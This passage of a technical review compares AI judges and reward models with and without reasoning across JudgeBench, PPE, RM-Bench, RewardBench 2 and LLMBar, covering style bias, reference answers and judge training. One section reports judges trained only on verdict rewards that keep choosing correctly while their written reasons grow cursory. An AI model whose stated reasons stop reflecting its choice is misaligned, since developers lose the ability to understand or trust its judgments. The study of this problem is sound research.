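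Knowledge questions could account for a loss of this size. R1 got 23 fewer pairs right than V3, and Zhang and colleagues count 308 knowledge pairs in the combined set. If the two judges scored the same in every other category, R1 would have to trail V3 by 7.5 percentage points in knowledge. If R1 was ahead in math or code, it would have to trail by more.

The training explanation is weaker. In Tan and colleagues' results, knowledge was R1's worst category, but it was also the worst for o1-preview and for o3-mini at every effort level. R1 scored 59.1% in knowledge, slightly above the 58.4% of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues found limited or even negative gains in knowledge from turning on thinking in small Qwen3 models, so a judge can lose accuracy there without R1's training. The word "zero" also fits the related model R1-Zero better than R1, because DeepSeek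 gave R1 some worked examples before reinforcement learning.

V3's score may be as unusual as R1's. V3 has the highest accuracy of the eight judges in the table, while R1 is close to QwQ-32B and the larger Qwen3 thinking model. Some of the gap between V3 and R1 may also be chance, because it is only 1.7 times its standard error. R1 is probably weaker than V3 on knowledge, but Huang and colleagues do not measure how often either judge makes up facts on these pairs, so the cause is unknown.

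### GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 with reasoning on and off

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) later used the test on much newer models. It compared 14 decision-only judges, which return a probability for each possible verdict and write no text, with four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The four were GPT-5.6 with reasoning off, GPT-5.6 at medium reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking, and Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. The paper also tested a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-4B, with and without reasoning.

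Every judge received the same rubric, which puts correctness first, then explicit instructions, then helpfulness. The GPT, Claude and Qwen judges could output only a verdict and a probability, so without reasoning, they had no space to work through the problem before giving a verdict. In Tan and colleagues' main tests, the standard judges wrote an answer first. The output restriction makes the comparison cleaner, but it may also understate how well standard judges would do if they could write a short explanation.

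On JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score from 84.4% to 93.1% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 65.6% to 84.0%. The smaller model gained about twice as many points, but reasoning eliminated a little over half of each model's errors. Qwen's 65.6% combines both answer orders, while its 84.0% comes from a single order. With a single order in both modes, its score rose from 62.9% to 84.0%, a slightly larger gain.

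Qwen3.5-4B had at most 4,000 tokens, or word fragments, for its reasoning and verdict together. On 63% of the pairs it ran out, so its reasoning was cut off and it had to give a verdict immediately. Those verdicts were still correct 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the verdicts it reached within the limit. With thinking, the model also beat the much larger Qwen3.5-27B without thinking, which scored 77.4% on the same pairs in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study that mainly compares a decision-only judge with GPT-6.

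The scoring here is more lenient than in the 2024 tests, which makes these scores look better by comparison. Subramanian averages the probabilities from the two orders, so a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped can still get the pair right. Qwen3.5-4B without thinking changed its verdict on 43.1% of the pairs. Its single-order accuracy of 62.9% counts each of those pairs as half right, so it was right in both orders on about 41% of pairs. That would put it level with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 40.9% in Tan and colleagues' test.

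GPT-5.6 changed 9.7% of its verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with it. Under the stricter rule, it would score roughly 80% and 93%, and the gain from reasoning would grow from about 9 points to about 13. Part of the benefit of reasoning is therefore consistency, which Subramanian's headline scores largely leave out.

### Where the remaining errors are

Subramanian also gives accuracy by source, in percent, for three of these judges.

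| Judge | Math | Coding | Logic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 89 | 77 | 64 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 90 | 96 | 77 | 84 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 92 | 98 | 96 | 94 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 is within two points of Opus in math and coding, a difference of about one pair in each category. It trails by 19 points in logic and 10 in knowledge, and about 47 of its roughly 54 errors are in those two categories. The remaining gap has moved from math and code to logic and knowledge, although logic was already a weak point for standard judges in 2024. Coding has changed the most, since GPT-4o got only 60% of the coding pairs right under the stricter rule.

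GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 come from different developers, so the gap between them does not measure what reasoning adds. Subramanian does not break down the results for GPT-5.6 with reasoning by source, but the overall score shows roughly where the gains were. Reasoning corrected a net 30 of the 350 verdicts. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 made only about seven errors in math and coding combined, so at least 23 of the 30 corrections, or about three quarters, must be in logic and knowledge.

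The split between those two is less certain. If GPT-5.6 with reasoning matches Opus in math, coding and logic, about ten of the corrections would be in knowledge, raising its score there by around 6 points. Its knowledge score could have stayed flat only if it made almost no mistakes in the other three categories.

This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that small Qwen3 models gain most from thinking in math and coding. Without thinking, small models make many mistakes in math and code, while GPT-5.6 makes almost none for reasoning to correct. On knowledge questions, a small model may not have learned the fact it needs, and thinking longer cannot supply it. A large model is more likely to have learned the fact and to need reasoning only to apply it, as in MMLU-Pro's physics and chemistry questions, which often require calculation as well as recall.

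JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so recent models may have seen some of its questions in training. This would raise the scores they get without reasoning and leave less room for reasoning to improve them.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Subramanian's tests on PPE provide a same-model comparison by subject. Each question comes with 16 answers, some right and some wrong, and the judge scores each one separately from 1 to 100. The judge gets credit if its top-scoring answer is correct, with credit shared among ties. This is closer to how developers use judges to pick one answer from many attempts. Each subject has 60 questions, so the standard errors are large.

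| Questions | Random pick (%) | GPT-5.6, no reasoning (%) | GPT-5.6, reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 35.8 | 75.3 | 94.5 | 19.2 | 6.3 | 78% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.8 | 61.6 | 87.5 | 25.9 | 7.6 | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro (college exams) | 46.6 | 86.4 | 91.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 39% |
| MBPP+ (short Python tasks) | 59.0 | 85.1 | 80.4 | −4.7 | 6.9 | −32% |

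Across the first three sets, which have a single correct answer per question, reasoning raises GPT-5.6's score from 74.4% to 91.2%. The gain is clear in math and graduate-level science. On MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the gain is about as large as its standard error. This result is in the same direction as the estimate from the JudgeBench totals but would not be convincing alone.

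Math again has a large gap, even though the same model without reasoning judged 90% of JudgeBench's math pairs correctly. The format probably matters. A judge given two conflicting solutions can look for the step where they differ, but here the judge scores one solution at a time. It also has more chances to fail, because scoring a single wrong answer too high can lead to the wrong selection. The near absence of a math gap on JudgeBench may therefore be due more to the pairwise format than to the subject.

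The scoring scale also affects the result. In an earlier run with scores from 1 to 6, GPT-5.6 without reasoning gave the top score to an average of 14.6 of the 16 answers, so its scores barely distinguished them. Its accuracy on the three single-answer sets was about 44%, compared with 41% for a random pick. Reasoning raised this to about 53%, a gain roughly half as large as on the finer scale. Developers who use a coarse scale could therefore conclude that reasoning adds little.

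The apparent loss on Python tasks is smaller than its standard error. On the coarse scale, reasoning raised the score on the same tasks from 61.0% to 70.9%, so there is no good evidence that reasoning makes GPT-5.6 worse at judging code.

### Code and proofs

Other tests of code favour reasoning judges more clearly. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) covers writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. Standard judges such as Claude 3.5 scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking beat judges with up to 70 billion parameters. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, did less well, averaging 66.2%. These comparisons are all between different models. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, which suggests that standard judges have improved a great deal since 2025, though the problems are different.

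Proofs are a harder kind of math to judge because every step has to be correct, not just the final result. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) varied how much individual models reasoned. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the recorded pass-or-fail decisions 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about four times as much reasoning at high effort as at its default setting, but scored 84% at both. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, and the corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

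The Gemini result suggests that the benefit of reasoning can level off well before accuracy reaches 100%. It does not show that reasoning is useless for judging proofs, because the default setting already used about 2,400 reasoning tokens. Unlike Gemini, o3-mini was still improving at its highest setting, on JudgeBench's logic and coding pairs.

*Multi-Crit* (2025) used tests with images to compare InternVL3.5, an open model that reads images and text, with thinking on and off. Here too, thinking helped more with reasoning that has a verifiable answer than with open-ended tasks. The smaller versions improved clearly on both, while the larger ones gained little.

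### Giving the judge a reference answer

If a judge fails mainly because it cannot solve the problem, giving it an answer to check against should help. Subramanian tested this by having GPT-5.6, with reasoning, write one short reference answer to each question. A decision-only judge then estimated whether the final answer in each response agreed with the reference, without having to solve the problem itself.

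On JudgeBench, 11 of the 14 decision-only judges scored between 90.3% and 93.4% when given a reference answer, while GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% using its own reasoning. Kev-4B, a decision-only judge with 4 billion parameters, rose from 66.6% to 88.0% with a reference. It improved from 67% to 93% in logic, from 66% to 86% in knowledge, from 73% to 91% in math and from 57% to 79% in coding. Coding remained its weakest category, probably because a program rarely has a short final answer to compare.

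The method worked equally well on PPE's three single-answer sets. The 14 decision-only judges each chose a correct answer for 87.2% to 92.8% of the questions, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 74.4% without it. Judges use the same reference for all 16 answers to a question, so a model has to reason about the problem only once, but a wrong reference can mislead the judge about all 16.

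In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment on RewardBench, a reference answer helped less than thinking did. This may be because most of the reasoning pairs there are code, and two correct programs can look very different. The references also came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and may have contained more mistakes.

Reference quality probably also explains why GPT-4o gained so little on JudgeBench from writing its own answer first. It could solve only about 55% of the questions, so many of its references would have been wrong. Subramanian's judges used references from a much stronger solver.

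A reference answer can make a judge less accurate when a question has many acceptable answers. On RewardBench 2's focus items, where the wrong answers drift off topic, Kev-4B scored 93% when it chose directly among the four answers and 70% when it checked each one against a reference. On precise instruction following, its score fell from 45% to 28% with the reference, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two good answers to such a request can differ completely, so an answer's agreement with the reference reveals little about whether it did what the user asked.

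## RM-Bench and judges trained to reason

RM-Bench's math and code pairs come from GPT-4o by much the same process as JudgeBench's. But Liu and colleagues also produced every answer in three styles, so the benchmark can show whether a judge responds to an answer's content or its appearance.

### One item through the grid

The first style is GPT-4o's usual answer, which is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bulleted lists. For the second style, GPT-4o removed the formatting from that answer. For the third, it cut the text down to the key points.

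One code item requires a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halfway cases going away from zero. In the prompt's two examples, 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The correct answer handles halfway cases separately, while the wrong one just calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds them to the nearest even number and so returns 14 for 14.5. The built-in function returns the right result for 15.5, so a judge that tries only that number will miss the bug.

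The nine comparisons for this item are:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The bug is the same in all nine comparisons, so a judge that runs 14.5 through the code gets them all right. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, gets every easy comparison right, every hard one wrong and half of the normal ones right, for an average of 50%. An average near 50% can therefore come from a strong preference for elaborate answers as well as from guessing.

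The versions differ slightly in content as well as style, because both longer wrong answers add a false claim that Python's function rounds away from zero. This claim may mislead a judge that doesn't check it, but it is also a second error that a careful judge could catch. The style difference also varies by domain. Concise chat answers average 40 tokens and formatted ones more than 400, while code answers grow only from about 500 tokens to about 660. Hard pairs therefore test a judge's resistance to style much more severely in chat than in code.

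### Reward models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The 20 best scored between 51% and 71% on math and between 50% and 59% on code. Random guessing would score 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall, scored 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code. Chen and colleagues report that the same model scores 96.2% in RewardBench's reasoning category.

Its math score varies greatly with style, from 87.6% on easy pairs to 65.9% on normal pairs and 28.4% on hard pairs. The hard score is far below 50%, which means it usually preferred the more elaborate solution even when that solution was wrong. On normal pairs, where the styles matched, it could sometimes tell right from wrong. Style bias therefore partly explains the near-chance averages of 2024.

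Liu and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict how useful a reward model is in training. They compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the math, code and safety results of language models trained with them. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Four reward models is a very small sample, and neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

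### How RM-R1 learns to judge

A year later, Chen and colleagues trained the RM-R1 judges to reason at length about such pairs. They built two versions at each of three sizes. The first version starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a standard model trained to follow instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for about 8,700 preference pairs. About a quarter of this reasoning was wrong, mostly on harder chat items, so they gave OpenAI's o3 the correct verdicts and had it rewrite the reasoning to fit. They first trained the Qwen model to imitate the resulting reasoning, a step called distillation.

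The next stage was reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The model wrote seven judgments for each pair. Each judgment scored +1 if its verdict was correct and −1 if it was incorrect, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. The training algorithm then made the judgments that scored above the average of the seven more likely.

Following its prompt, the model classifies each item as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning item, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat item, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. About two thirds of the training pairs involve reasoning, including 8,000 pairs of code with planted bugs.

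The second version starts from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, using 800,000 examples. Chen and colleagues skipped training it on reasoning written by Claude or o3 and went straight to reinforcement learning. Both versions write out their reasoning and learn from nearly the same preference pairs. They differ mainly in how much general reasoning training they had first, so this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison on RM-Bench, though it doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

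### Which domains improve

Each cell shows two accuracies, first for the version built on the instruction-tuned model and then for the one built on the distilled model, with the difference in parentheses.

| Domain | 7B (%) | 14B (%) | 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 66.6, 64.0 (−2.6) | 75.6, 71.8 (−3.8) | 75.3, 74.2 (−1.1) |
| Math | 67.0, 83.9 (+16.9) | 75.4, 90.5 (+15.1) | 80.2, 91.8 (+11.6) |
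| Code | 54.6, 56.2 (+1.6) | 60.6, 69.5 (+8.9) | 66.8, 74.1 (+7.3) |
| Safety | 92.6, 85.3 (−7.3) | 93.6, 94.1 (+0.5) | 93.9, 95.4 (+1.5) |

If n is the number of prompts, the standard error of a difference is 2 to 3 points in math, 4 to 5 in code, 5 to 6 in chat and about 2 in safety. The math gain is clear at every model size and removes 51% to 61% of the errors. The code gains at 14B and 32B are about twice their standard errors, so they are probably real, but they remove less than a quarter of the errors.

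There is no detectable change on RM-Bench's Chat category. The distilled version scores lower at all three sizes, but by less than one standard error each time. All three comparisons use the same 129 prompts, so they are not independent evidence of a decline.

At 7B, code barely improves and safety gets worse. DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model from a Qwen model specialised in math and the two larger ones from general models, so the 7B results may have little to do with reasoning.

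The distilled version is also harder to mislead with style. With distillation, the 32B score across all domains rises from 86.3% to 89.5% on easy pairs, from 80.5% to 85.4% on normal ones and from 70.4% to 76.7% on hard ones. The distilled judge is still nearly nine points less accurate on hard pairs than on normal ones.

On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 realistic scenarios, the version built on the instruction-tuned model leads instead, by 11.3 points at 7B, 0.7 at 14B and 3.2 at 32B. More general training in reasoning gave these judges a large advantage in math but none on RMB.

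### What training alone does

A judge can improve because it reasons or just because it has been trained to judge. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B instruction-tuned model on the same preference pairs to return only a verdict.

| Training | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,000 pairs, verdict only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| The same pairs, reasoning and verdict | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
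| All pairs, verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| All pairs, full RM-R1 training | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The untrained model scores 85.8% on RewardBench. Training it to give verdicts without written reasoning raises the score to 90.9%, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 5.6 for full RM-R1 training. Nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench therefore comes from learning the task. Full RM-R1 training leads verdict-only training by more on RM-Bench (3.7 points) and RMB (7.1 points).

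The first two rows make the cleaner comparison because both models learned by imitation from the same pairs, while the full RM-R1 training also added reinforcement learning. In this comparison, reasoning adds 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB, and only the RMB gain is clearly larger than the noise.

This result fits poorly with the view that reasoning helps mainly in math and code. Chen and colleagues describe RM-Bench as the most reasoning-intensive of the three benchmarks, so on that view it should have gained the most. One possible explanation is that the reasoning texts, which a verdict-only model isn't trained on, also passed on information from Claude and o3 about what makes a good answer.

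Chen and colleagues break down their RewardBench results by category. Reinforcement learning alone, without imitation, raised the 32B model's accuracy from 86.3% to 94.4% in reasoning, from 74.3% to 81.5% in hard chat and from 86.8% to 89.7% in safety. Accuracy in chat fell from 95.8% to 92.5%. The gains in reasoning and hard chat, which they call slight, are most of what the full method achieves. That method starts with imitation and reaches 95.2% in reasoning and 83.1% in hard chat. The imitation stage mainly restored the accuracy lost in ordinary chat. In reasoning, the full method scores about a point below the best version without imitation.

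### Starting from a reasoning model

Starting from a model that already reasons well shows what judge training can still add. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained QwQ-32B in three stages. The model first went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The resulting model then wrote several judgments for each pair, and a score picked the best of the correct ones. The score is the average probability the model gave to the words of its reasoning, multiplied by the average probability it gave to the verdict, so it favours reasoning the model produced with confidence. The original QwQ-32B learned to imitate the selected judgments, then went through reinforcement learning on pairs it still got wrong at least some of the time.

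Chen, Gao and colleagues also used such texts to train three standard models by imitation. The table gives RewardBench accuracy before and after training, in percent.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, all three stages | 95.3, 96.1 | 80.5, 83.6 | 88.5, 90.8 | 97.5, 98.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 91.8, 93.6 | 52.0, 74.0 | 78.9, 86.9 | 62.5, 74.0 |
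| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation | 96.7, 93.5 | 60.1, 76.5 | 81.7, 85.3 | 80.7, 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, imitation | 95.4, 95.3 | 67.3, 81.7 | 84.7, 87.8 | 81.7, 93.8 |

QwQ scored 97.5% in RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers math and code, before any training as a judge, so general training in reasoning was enough there. Judge training added most in hard chat and safety. After its first stage, the hard chat score had risen to 86.5%, but the chat score had dropped to 91.6%. By the end of the last stage, chat had fully recovered and hard chat had lost about half of its gain.

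All three standard models improved most on hard chat, by 14 to 22 points. These gains combine the effects of practice and reasoning, which can't be separated because none of the models had a counterpart trained only on verdicts. The selection score contributed little, since randomly chosen reasoning texts that reached the right verdict gave overall results within a point of the selected ones.

On RM-Bench, ReasonGRM scores 86.3% overall, and the best RM-R1 judge scores 83.9%. The two start from different reasoning models, so the lead does not show that ReasonGRM's three-stage method is better.

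*JudgeLRM* (2025) examined the limits of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates finished judgments. It estimated the share of items that need reasoning in each category of PandaLM, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts. Fine-tuning helped less in categories where that share was larger, though this is a correlation, and the categories may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. *JudgeLRM* then trained judges using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct judgments, and these judges did particularly well on tasks that need reasoning.

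The approach worked less well on harder pairs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, JudgeLRM scored 59.9% on RM-Bench's math and 51.9% on its code, about the same as the reward models of 2024. Rewarding correct verdicts can encourage a model to use the reasoning ability it has, but a model that cannot solve the problems will still misjudge many answers.

### Correct verdicts for poor reasons

Chen and colleagues illustrate RM-R1's reasoning with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer lists eleven symptoms, and the other explains seven. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning preferred the list because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the seven-symptom answer, in agreement with the label. But one of its reasons was that vision loss is not typical of the disease, although sickle-cell disease can cause vision loss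 by damaging the retina. The verdict still counts as correct in an accuracy score, which measures only whether the judge's choice matches the label.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well judges' reasons match those of human experts. They used preference pairs for which experts had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and another model counted how many of those points appeared among the judge's reasons. Even the best judges matched only about 40% of the experts' points.

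In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean 100 characters. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini both chose the better answer. o3 checked the length and found that the other answer never named the product. o3-mini relied on a claim in the better answer's heading that it kept within 100 characters, and also praised the emoji.

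Wang and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning in two ways. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied that reward by a score for matching the experts' points, so a judge earned nothing for good reasons with a wrong verdict and little for a correct verdict with poor reasons. RM-Bench accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model and reward | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
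|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 72.3 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 75.7 | 95.7 | 82.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 |

Wang and colleagues infer from the code results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench that rewarding verdicts alone does not teach a judge a reliable notion of correct code. The accuracies only modestly support this. The RM-Bench gains in code, 4.4 and 3.1 points, are about one standard error each, and the larger model's chat accuracy improved twice as much as its code accuracy. Both judges trained only on verdict rewards also beat the best RM-R1 judge on code, though they start from newer models.

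The gains are clearer on JudgeBench, where the smaller model improved by 9.1 points and the larger one by 6.3. On code, the larger model went from 32 to 40 correct pairs out of 42, while the smaller one gained only two. Knowledge accounted for more than half of the net gain in correct pairs, with 17 of 32 for the smaller model and 12 of 22 for the larger. Rewarding good reasons seems to help judges in general, not especially on code.

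The judges' written reasons are better evidence for Wang and colleagues' concern. During training, judges rewarded only for their verdicts and judges also rewarded for their reasons earned almost the same reward for verdicts, but verdict-only training made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Agreement with the experts' points fell from 25% to 21%, but rose to 37% when the reward included reasons.

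The rise to 37% is unsurprising, since the judge was trained on that measure. The fall to 21% matters more, because it shows that a judge can learn to pick the right answer while giving less and less evidence for its choice. The judge may still have examined the code and then written a cursory summary. But a developer who reads its reasons to find out why it preferred one program would learn little.

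### Style and substance in newer judges

The RM-Bench tests by Li and colleagues show how much style still matters. The tests used 500 of the prompts to compare JEV, a commercial decision-only judge, with GPT-6 reasoning at low effort. Each cell gives JEV's accuracy, then GPT-6's, with JEV's lead or deficit in parentheses.

| Domain | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0, 84.9 (+10.1) | 87.7, 86.8 (+0.9) | 68.2, 77.4 (−9.1) |
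| Math | 86.3, 95.0 (−8.7) | 80.1, 96.3 (−16.2) | 73.2, 96.6 (−23.4) |
| Code | 76.9, 87.9 (−10.9) | 72.6, 90.0 (−17.4) | 67.6, 89.4 (−21.8) |
| Safety, should refuse | 97.8, 93.5 (+4.4) | 97.2, 96.0 (+1.2) | 96.9, 97.2 (−0.3) |
| Safety, should answer | 89.0, 88.6 (+0.5) | 89.5, 88.1 (+1.4) | 80.4, 90.0 (−9.6) |

On hard pairs, JEV trails GPT-6 in both math and chat, but for different reasons. In math, JEV is 16.2 points behind even when the styles match, which is more than two thirds of its deficit on hard pairs. In code, the gap with matched styles is about four fifths of the deficit. Most of the deficit in math and code therefore comes from failing to find the error, and misleading style adds the rest.

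In chat, JEV notices planted factual errors about as often as GPT-6 does when the two answers match in style. It falls behind only on hard pairs, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. The same preference for elaborate answers gives JEV a ten-point lead on easy pairs, where the more elaborate answer is correct, so that lead doesn't reflect better judgment. Averaging the three conditions hides this difference, with JEV at 83.6% in chat and GPT-6 at 83.0%. The difference would matter in training, because a model that learned from JEV's verdicts would also be rewarded for length and formatting.

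Style also affects GPT-6, mainly in chat, where its accuracy falls from 86.8% on normal pairs to 77.4% on hard ones. Its accuracy in math and code hardly changes. Once a judge has worked out the answer to a math problem, extra explanation gives it little reason to accept a wrong answer. In chat, a long answer with one false statement may also contain a lot of correct and useful information, so even after a judge finds the error by reasoning, it still has to decide how much the error matters.

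JEV and GPT-6 are very different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the contrast. The same tests include Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that also writes no text. Across all domains, it scores 91.9% on easy pairs, 87.3% on normal ones and 70.6% on hard ones, while GPT-6 stays between 90% and 92%. The best reward model of 2024 scored 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard ones. Reward models have clearly improved without writing any reasoning, but Skywork-Reward-V2 still scores about 17 points lower when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

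## Instruction following on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar

In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the wrong answer contains a false statement, but an answer can also be entirely true and fail because it isn't what the user asked for. Jayarao and colleagues had Qwen3 4B judge RewardBench's hard chat category, which comes mostly from LLMBar. Thinking mode was right and non-thinking mode wrong in 22.5% of the verdicts. The model's accuracy in each mode implies that the reverse happened in only 3.8%, so thinking corrected about six verdicts for every new mistake. This result already counts against the usual summary, which groups instruction following with chat among the things that reasoning does little for.

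### Exact constraints and looser requests

Some instructions are precise enough for a program to check. A user may ask for exactly three sentences or, in an example from Malik and colleagues, an answer without the letter u. To check whether a response complies, the judge has to count or search through the text.

Other requests are looser, such as an LLMBar item that asks for an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. In one answer, the chicken explores the sections and looks for new books, and in the other it disrupts the library and may have to leave. Zeng and colleagues label the first answer better because the second describes what would really happen. No program can test for imagination, but most people who reread the request would probably agree with the label.

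Reasoning could help a judge check exact constraints carefully. For looser requests, it could help the judge stay focused on what the user wanted, even when the answer that doesn't provide it is longer or better written.

### How LLMBar tries to mislead a judge

LLMBar's 100 natural pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. Zeng and colleagues removed pairs where the preference was only a matter of taste, such as two equally good yes-or-no questions, one about lunch and one about a meeting. They edited other pairs until one answer clearly followed the instruction better.

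Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs to be deceptive. For the largest group, they took an instruction and found a similar one in the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger source answered the similar one. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96", and the wrong one explains the general formula in full sentences. Zeng and colleagues then tested ChatGPT-based judges on every candidate pair and dropped the pairs that these judges mostly got right.

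The study also contains an early result that supports the usual summary. With general rules for judging in the prompt, GPT-4 got 80.8% of the adversarial pairs right when it gave only a verdict and 76.6% when it wrote a brief explanation first. On the natural pairs, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.5%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often showed an even stronger bias towards the superficially better answer. The drop on the adversarial pairs is only about 1.3 standard errors, although it appears in all four groups of those pairs.

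Other kinds of writing before the verdict did not lower accuracy. When GPT-4 first wrote up to three questions about what a good answer to the request needed, it scored 82.0%. For a request for three health tips, its first question was whether the answer gave exactly three. The rules, under which the judge had to put the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, had a larger effect than any of this writing. They raised verdict-only accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%.

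### Long reasoning on the same pairs

Results for models trained to reason at length look very different. The table combines four pairs of related models from Huang and colleagues with two same-model comparisons from Subramanian. Most of the Huang scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 319, so they seem to cover only the adversarial pairs. Subramanian used all 419 pairs.

| Standard judge | Reasoning judge | Standard (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Errors removed |
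|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 67.7 | 79.3 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 59.3 | 83.1 | 23.8 | 3.5 | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 64.6 | 77.6 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 67.3 | 84.7 | 17.4 | 2.9 | 53% |
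| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | 87.8 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 15% |

The reasoning judge scores higher in every row, and four of the six gains are more than three times their standard error. Among the related models, the standard judges score from 59% to 76%, while the reasoning judges all score between 78% and 83%. DeepSeek's gain is therefore small mainly because its standard judge already scores relatively high.

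The results for Qwen3.5-4B are the strongest evidence against the usual summary, because they compare the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning removed a little over half of its errors on LLMBar, about the same share as on JudgeBench's knowledge, logic, math and coding questions. A larger thinking budget might have improved its results further. On 26% of the LLMBar pairs, the model used all 4,000 of its thinking tokens and had to answer immediately. It got 70.9% of those pairs right, compared with 89.6% of the others, though the pairs that took longest were probably also the hardest.

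The usual summary looks right for GPT-5.6. Its gain from reasoning is smaller than the standard error, and reasoning removed 15% of its errors here, compared with more than half on JudgeBench. The best of Subramanian's decision-only judges reached 88.5% on LLMBar. The best standard judges now don't often misjudge the pairs that Zeng and colleagues selected in 2023 because they fooled ChatGPT.

Some of the remaining errors may also be matters of opinion. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs. In one item, a user asks for a nickname. One answer suggests "Nickname", and the other asks the user for an interesting fact to base a nickname on. Zeng and colleagues prefer the second, but a judge could reasonably object that only the first supplied a nickname. Longer reasoning won't reliably make a judge agree with the benchmark's label on such a pair.

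### Making a judge return to the request

Huang and colleagues report that reasoning judges repeatedly go back to the evaluation instructions and check that they are following them. They tested this on pairs of answers in which one was better overall but the other was better in one respect, such as helpfulness. A judge that first chose the better answer overall should switch when told to consider only that respect. The reasoning judge switched more often than the standard judge in all four model pairs: 95% versus 88% of the time for the DeepSeek pair, 91% versus 83% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair, 97% versus 96% for the Qwen3-30B pair, and 91% versus 83% for the Qwen3-Next pair.

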